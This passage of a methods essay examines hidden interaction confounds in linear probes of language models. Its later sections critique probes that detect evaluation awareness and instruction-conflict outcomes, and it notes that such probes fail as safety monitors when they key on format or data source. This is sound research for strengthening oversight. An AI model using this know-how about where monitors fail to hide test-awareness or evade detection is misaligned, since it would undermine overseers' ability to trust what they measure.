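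With ten binary variables and 1,000 texts, most cells hold too few texts for a vote. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, works better. It builds many decision trees, which each split the texts by one variable after another, and combines their predictions. An ensemble of trees with a single split only adds up rules about single variables, so it misses the XOR just as logistic regression does. A three-way product needs trees at least three levels deep. Even deep trees can miss an exact XOR if there are many variables, because they choose each split for its immediate gain, and splitting by topic alone gains nothing. The correlation of the label with every product of two or three variables is therefore also worth calculating. Ten variables have 165 such products. In 1,000 texts with random labels, the largest of these correlations would usually be about 0.09, so only larger ones deserve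 attention.

Numerical variables such as length should go into the trees as numbers. Suppose every true statement has 10 words, while half of the false ones have 5 and the other half have 15. The average length is 10 in both classes, so length is uncorrelated with truth. Yet a tree with two splits labels every statement correctly, and even a linear probe on length can get 75% by calling everything over 12 words false. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) reports a real case from brain imaging. Participants pressed a button 12 times per run with the left hand and three times with the right, so the right-hand estimates were noisier. A linear classifier could then tell the hands apart in large regions across the whole brain, even in the first two seconds after the press, before the blood signal that scanners measure had time to respond. With 12 presses for each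 hand, this early effect largely disappeared.

Nuisance-only baselines cannot detect confounds that come from unlisted variables or from products that include the label. In the dataset with 360 affirmative and 40 negated statements, every nuisance-only baseline scores 50%, although a probe could learn match instead of truth. Counting the texts in each cell reveals this problem.

### A baseline for instruction conflicts

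Chat models take instructions from a system prompt, which the developer writes, and from the user. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models contradictory instructions, such as a system prompt that demanded JSON (a data format) and a user who wanted plain English. They wrote 41 conflicts, ran each in both directions, and phrased each side's instruction in five styles. For three of the models, they trained probes to predict from the activations whether the model would obey the system prompt or the user.

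Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system prompt in only 10% of the conflicts, so the dataset samples equal numbers of both outcomes. Because this balances the label overall but not within each conflict, a logistic regression was also trained on metadata alone (the conflict, the two styles and the direction). The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes.

| Model | Metadata only | Difference-of-means probe | Logistic regression probe | Difference of means, corrected for covariance |
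|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The difference-of-means probe scores 0.81, which is no better than the baseline of predicting the outcome from the prompt the model received. The best probes beat that baseline by 16 to 20 points. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also shuffled the outcomes and retrained, and accuracy fell to about 0.5, which shows that the probe was not succeeding by memorising its training examples. But this control cannot rule out a confound, because shuffling also breaks the link between outcomes and metadata.

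Their baseline has no combination terms. Its score is the sum of a weight for the conflict, a weight for each style, and a weight for the direction, which is the same in all 41 conflicts. This is a strong assumption, because a model may prefer one of the two formats whoever asks for it. Suppose that in one conflict the system prompt wins 90% of the time in the first direction and 10% in the second, while in another conflict the figures are reversed. Each conflict and each direction then has an even split, so the additive baseline is at chance, but a baseline with conflict-by-direction terms gets 90%. The 400 statements have the same pattern.

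There is some evidence that direction matters in this way. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B obey the system prompt by adding a vector to its activations. In the JSON conflict, this raised obedience to 85% when the system prompt required plain English, but left it near zero when the prompt required JSON. Because the activations were altered, these results only suggest that the unaltered model has a similar preference.

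Conflict-by-direction terms would add 40 weights to the baseline, and all the pairwise terms together would add 384, which is few enough to fit on the 5,000 examples used for the logistic regression probes. The new terms would probably raise the baseline and shrink the 17-point lead on Llama-3.1-8B. If the baseline reached 0.90, the best probe would lead by seven points and the logistic regression probe by two. Neither lead would measure how much the probe relies on metadata, because a probe that ignored the metadata entirely could also score 0.97. The baseline shows only how much of the accuracy could be explained by metadata.

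An earlier study used much weaker baselines. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Their main probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters, and 0.517 for a random direction. From these results, they concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features and was not simply exploiting spurious correlations.

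These comparisons take one variable at a time, so they would miss a combination of length and formatting. AUROC also measures only whether longer prompts tend to be tests, so it would miss a dataset where the tests are all of medium length. The probe had an advantage too, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers on the same dataset they used for the comparison. They noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often contained more structured or formatted elements, and that it classified some mathematics questions from real users as tests. A tree ensemble trained on length, special characters, subject and whether the prompt lists answer options would be a much harder baseline to beat.

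### Accuracy for each cell and each label

Pooled accuracy can hide cells where a probe fails, as it did for the two-input probe trained on 360 affirmative and 40 negated statements. A table with the accuracy for each cell would show these failures.

A table like that would show nothing unusual for the 400 statements. The two-input probe classified 88% of statements correctly when the XOR agreed with the label and 78% when it did not.

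| Cell | Accuracy on true statements | Accuracy on false statements | Accuracy on the whole cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography, affirmative | 88% (of 70) | 78% (of 30) | 85% |
| Geography, negated | 78% (of 30) | 88% (of 70) | 85% |
| Biology, affirmative | 78% (of 30) | 88% (of 70) | 85% |
| Biology, negated | 88% (of 70) | 78% (of 30) | 85% |

Every cell has the same accuracy, and the confound appears only when we measure accuracy separately for each label. A report on a probe should therefore give the accuracy on each label within each cell.

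The check should also give the AUROC within each cell, because the two figures together help identify the kind of combination. A combination of nuisance variables has the same value for every text in a cell, so it moves all the scores in that cell up or down together. This makes one label easier to classify and the other harder, but it doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC. A product of the label and a nuisance variable changes the gap between the scores of true and false statements, which also changes the AUROC within the cell. The within-cell AUROC is also a fairer measure than the pooled AUROC of what a probe has learned, since no listed variable can help rank texts that share all their values. If a probe has a pooled AUROC of 0.95 but about 0.70 within cells, much of its success comes from telling the cells apart.

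Detailed tables need many texts, because a gap between 88% and 78% is two standard errors wide only with about 110 test texts on each side. A researcher who suspects one combination can use fewer texts by pooling the cells and grouping the texts by whether the combination agrees with the label. If each of the 400 statements serves as a test text once, the groups contain 280 and 120 texts, and the ten-point gap is more than two standard errors wide.

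A cell with no texts has no row in the table. For example, if all the statements are affirmative, even a perfect table cannot show how the probe will do on negated ones.

### Training on some cells and testing on others

One way to learn about missing cells is to leave some out of training on purpose. Neuroscientists use this test to find out how a brain area represents a variable. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) trained monkeys to respond to four pictures. The correct responses and the rewards depended on a hidden context that switched without warning. Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions. The researchers trained a linear classifier to read the context from neural activity in some of the conditions and tested it on the others. They averaged the results over all the ways of choosing the conditions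 and called this average *cross-condition generalization performance*.

The cross-condition score can differ greatly from ordinary accuracy. Just after a picture appeared, a classifier trained on all eight conditions could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 0.9 accuracy on new trials, but the cross-condition score was at chance. This can happen when each condition produces its own unrelated pattern of activity. With enough neurons, a plane can separate almost any four patterns from the other four, but a plane fitted to only some of the conditions doesn't help classify the rest.

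Bernardi and colleagues also describe an intermediate case. If four conditions form a square in the space of neural activity, a classifier trained on the two conditions along one side also works on the two along the opposite side, but no linear classifier can decode the XOR. Bending the square out of its plane makes the XOR linearly decodable and, if the bend is moderate, hardly affects this transfer between sides. LLaMA-2-13B behaved this way in Marks's experiment with "Alice" and "Bob".

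For a probing dataset with eight cells made from topic, polarity and length, a researcher can leave one cell or one value, such as all the negated statements, out of training at a time. Leaving out a cell tests whether the probe can handle a new combination of familiar values. Leaving out a value is a harder test, because the variable it belongs to is then constant in training.

A probe trained on all the cells may still work well even if these tests give poor scores. As with truth and polarity, the remedy is to include in the training data every value of the variable that will occur when the probe is used.

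The probes for instruction conflicts did poorly in a test of this kind. Balp-Straffon and colleagues grouped the conflicts into categories, trained probes on one category and tested them on another. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 on gpt-oss-20b. When probes were trained and tested within a single category, it averaged 0.68 and 0.65, compared with 0.95 and 0.93 for the best probes on the pooled data. Smaller training sets may explain part of this gap. But we would expect this pattern if the pooled probes got much of their accuracy from recognising the type of conflict, which makes a stronger metadata baseline more desirable.

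Some scores on held-out conditions fall clearly below chance, which means the probe's direction is reversed there. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports an example from people doing a task with prey on a screen. A classifier learned to tell from hippocampal activity whether the person's own position was on the left or the right. It scored 0.73 when tested on the position of the prey the person had chosen and 0.32 on the prey they had not chosen. Both scores were far from those obtained with shuffled labels, so the paper interprets the second as an inverted axis. Truth probes from the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B show the same reversal on negated statements.

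### When exact balance pushes scores below chance

A score below chance can also be an artefact of a balanced design. Görgen and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment with two conditions, A and B, and four runs. To balance the order of presentation, the researcher presents A first in two runs and B first in the other two. Suppose the brain does not distinguish A from B, and the scanner measures 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial. Then A and B both average 15, and a standard statistical test correctly finds no difference.

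The researcher trains a classifier on three runs and tests it on the fourth. If the researcher holds out a run with A first, the remaining three contain one run with A first and two with B first. The measurements in these runs are 10, 20 and 20 for A and 20, 10 and 10 for B, so the classifier learns that A goes with high values. In the held-out run A has the low value, and both predictions are wrong. The same thing happens whichever run the researcher holds out, so the accuracy is 0%.

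Görgen and colleagues cite a simpler case that Kohavi described in 1995. A classifier is tested on ten true and ten false statements by holding out one at a time and predicting whichever label is more common among the other 19. Holding out a true statement leaves nine true and ten false, so the classifier predicts "false". The reverse happens with a false statement, so every prediction is wrong. The accuracies below 50% on Marks's shuffled LLaMA-2-13B probably have the same cause.

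This artefact affects well-balanced datasets. If a cell has 20 true and 20 false statements, and eight of the 40 are drawn at random for the test set, a cell-majority baseline will score about 38% on average, although the cell contains no information about truth. With 24 true and 16 false statements, the baseline would score almost exactly the 60% that it should. A researcher might therefore mistake a perfectly balanced dataset for a faulty one, or overlook a slight imbalance because the artefact pulls its score back towards 50%.

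One remedy is to assign conditions at random instead of balancing them exactly. Görgen and colleagues simulated this for their four runs and found that accuracy averaged 50% but was never 50% in any single experiment. It was 0% in three eighths of the experiments, 75% in half and 100% in the remaining eighth. They got better results by holding out two runs at a time, one of each order, which gave 50% every time.

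The equivalent for a probing dataset is to split every cell and label in the same proportion, for example by training on 16 of every 20 texts and testing on the other four. Matched pairs should stay together, as should a statement and its negation. Otherwise, a probe that memorises the city from one version will be wrong about the other. Görgen and colleagues mention a similar mistake in medicine, where researchers put patients and their matched controls into different parts of a split.

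The same arithmetic can affect cross-condition tests. Among the affirmative statements in the set of 400, 70% of those about geography are true and 70% of those about biology are false. A probe that detects only topic and is trained on these statements will score 30% on the negated ones, where the pattern is reversed. A probe that has learned match instead of truth can produce the same score. Running the nuisance-only baseline on the same split helps tell the two explanations apart. If the baseline also falls to 30%, the dataset is responsible. If it stays at 50%, the reversal comes from how the model represents the label, or from a variable that is not on the list.

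Görgen and colleagues recommend routinely running the entire analysis, with the same classifier and the same splits, on each design variable in place of the real data. They call this the Same Analysis Approach. In their example, the variable "first or second trial" scores 0%, which reveals the problem before anyone scans a participant. A standard test on reaction times would have found nothing, because it does not split the data. They suggest starting with single variables, but interaction confounds also require testing the products of variables. They also suggest running the analysis on random data to show how far scores stray from 50% by chance.

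### Evaluation awareness in a two-by-two design

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applies several of these checks to probes for evaluation awareness. Researchers usually train such probes with benchmark questions as one class and real chatbot conversations as the other. Benchmark questions have a rigid layout, often with lettered answers, and real conversations rarely do, so format and context are effectively the same variable in the training data.

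Devbunova separated context (evaluation or deployment) from format (benchmark or casual) by using prompts for all four combinations. The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU (exam questions), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). The casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Devbunova had the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems to make the deployment prompts in benchmark format. The casual evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about conversations.

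Devbunova trained logistic regression probes on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned only from benchmark evaluation prompts and casual deployment prompts, and the crossed probe learned from all four cells. The table gives the percentage of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Correct answer | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
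|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format, evaluation | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual format, evaluation | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual format, deployment | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Benchmark format, deployment | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe correctly classified more than 99% of prompts in the two cells it was trained on but about 51% across all four cells, weighted equally, because it had learned to detect format. Crossing the variables cut the error rate on benchmark-style deployment prompts from 94.5% to 7.2%, with similar results at other layers. Devbunova also had the ShareGPT messages rewritten in a formal academic tone without changing their layout. The standard probe classified almost none of these as evaluation, so it was responding to layout rather than tone.

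Devbunova concludes that the crossed probe learned the underlying concept of an evaluation. We object that, on our reading of the design, each cell comes from its own source, so no source supplies prompts for both contexts.

| Format | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT, rewritten by DeepSeek-V3, slightly longer |
| Casual | MuTual, shorter | ShareGPT, lengths matched to the benchmark questions |

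A classifier that knew only the source of each prompt would therefore score 100%. The crossed probe could reach its accuracy by recognising ShareGPT messages, whatever their format, or by recognising MuTual lines and the style of three well-known benchmarks. Its perfect score on MuTual fits this explanation. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to suggest a test, and Devbunova acknowledges that these lines only approximate a real evaluation.

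Length may also help the crossed probe. Devbunova matched the lengths of the casual deployment prompts to those of the benchmark questions, which removes length as a clue for the standard probe, but did not match the other two cells. As a result, the evaluation prompts are shorter than the deployment prompts in both formats.

The test set cannot settle the question, because Devbunova drew it at random from the same pool as the training set, so it has the same sources and differences in length. The rewritten prompts also share their content with the original ShareGPT messages. Unless the split kept each message together with its rewrite, one version may have been in the training set and the other in the test set, both with the label "deployment".

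Devbunova ran one test on new sources, in which neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. Devbunova takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. The result could also mean that the crossed probe recognises particular sources. But a harmful request from a benchmark can look just like one from a real user, so even a sound probe for perceived evaluation might not flag the benchmark request.

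Better evidence would come from sources that appear under both labels. Someone could put the same ShareGPT message into a prompt that announces a test and into one that does not, as in the matched pairs of Heidari and colleagues, or let real users ask MMLU questions in their own words. An easier option is to add a second casual evaluation dataset and a second source of real conversations, then train on one of each and test on the others. The drop from 94.5% to 7.2% shows that crossing can break a probe's reliance on format, but it doesn't show what the probe relies on instead.

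### Why no cheap check covers every combination

Researchers who test algorithms for discrimination have the same problem. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population evenly split by race and gender, and a classifier that approves exactly the black men and the white women. The classifier approves half of each race and half of each gender, so it passes every check on race or gender alone, yet it rejects every black woman and every white man. The same pattern in a probing dataset, with the label in place of the classifier's decision and two nuisance variables in place of race and gender, is an XOR confound at full strength.

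Kearns and colleagues wanted to audit every group that combinations of attributes can define. With *d* yes/no attributes there are at least 2ᵈ such groups, but the sample size needed to estimate the disparity for all of them to within an error of ε grows only in proportion to *d*/ε².

Finding leftover combinations can be computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a group with a disparity is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts a label slightly better than chance, if one exists, even when no rule predicts it perfectly. For a probing dataset, this means that finding a group of texts with unbalanced labels is as hard as predicting the label from the nuisance variables, so an audit is equivalent to a nuisance-only baseline. The learning problem is hard in the worst case, even for rules as simple as "geography and negated and short".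 Under standard assumptions, no method is both fast and guaranteed to find every such group.

Checking every combination is practical for a short list of variables. Ten yes/no variables define 59,048 groups if each variable can be required, excluded or ignored, and a computer can check them in moments. With 40 variables there are about 10¹⁹ groups, which is too many to check. Long lists also cause a statistical problem when the dataset is small. A thousand yes/no variables, such as the presence of a thousand common words, have about 166 million three-way products. In 1,000 texts with random labels, the largest of their correlations with the label would be roughly 0.19, so a real correlation of 0.15 would go unnoticed.

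Kearns and colleagues stress that the hardness result concerns the worst case and that ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data. They used linear regression to search for groups in a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, and found that classifiers had violations like the one in their example. But the search method limits what an audit can find. In the original example, linear regression on race and gender would give both a weight of zero, just as it does for topic and polarity in the 400 statements. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that the problem remains hard even when the attributes follow a normal distribution, if a group can be any set of people on one side of a flat boundary. It gives a method with a guarantee for the narrower case of boundaries that pass through the origin.

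Kearns and colleagues also multiply each disparity by the group's share of the population, so that a very small group cannot dominate an audit. A dataset builder can use this weighting to decide which cells to fix first. In the 400 statements, each cell holds a quarter of the texts, and its share of true statements differs from one half by 20 points, which gives 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. A cell that holds 1% of a dataset and contains only true statements gets 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. However, the shares should describe the texts the probe will be used on. If negated statements are 1% of the dataset but 30% of the texts to be monitored, their weight should be 0.3.
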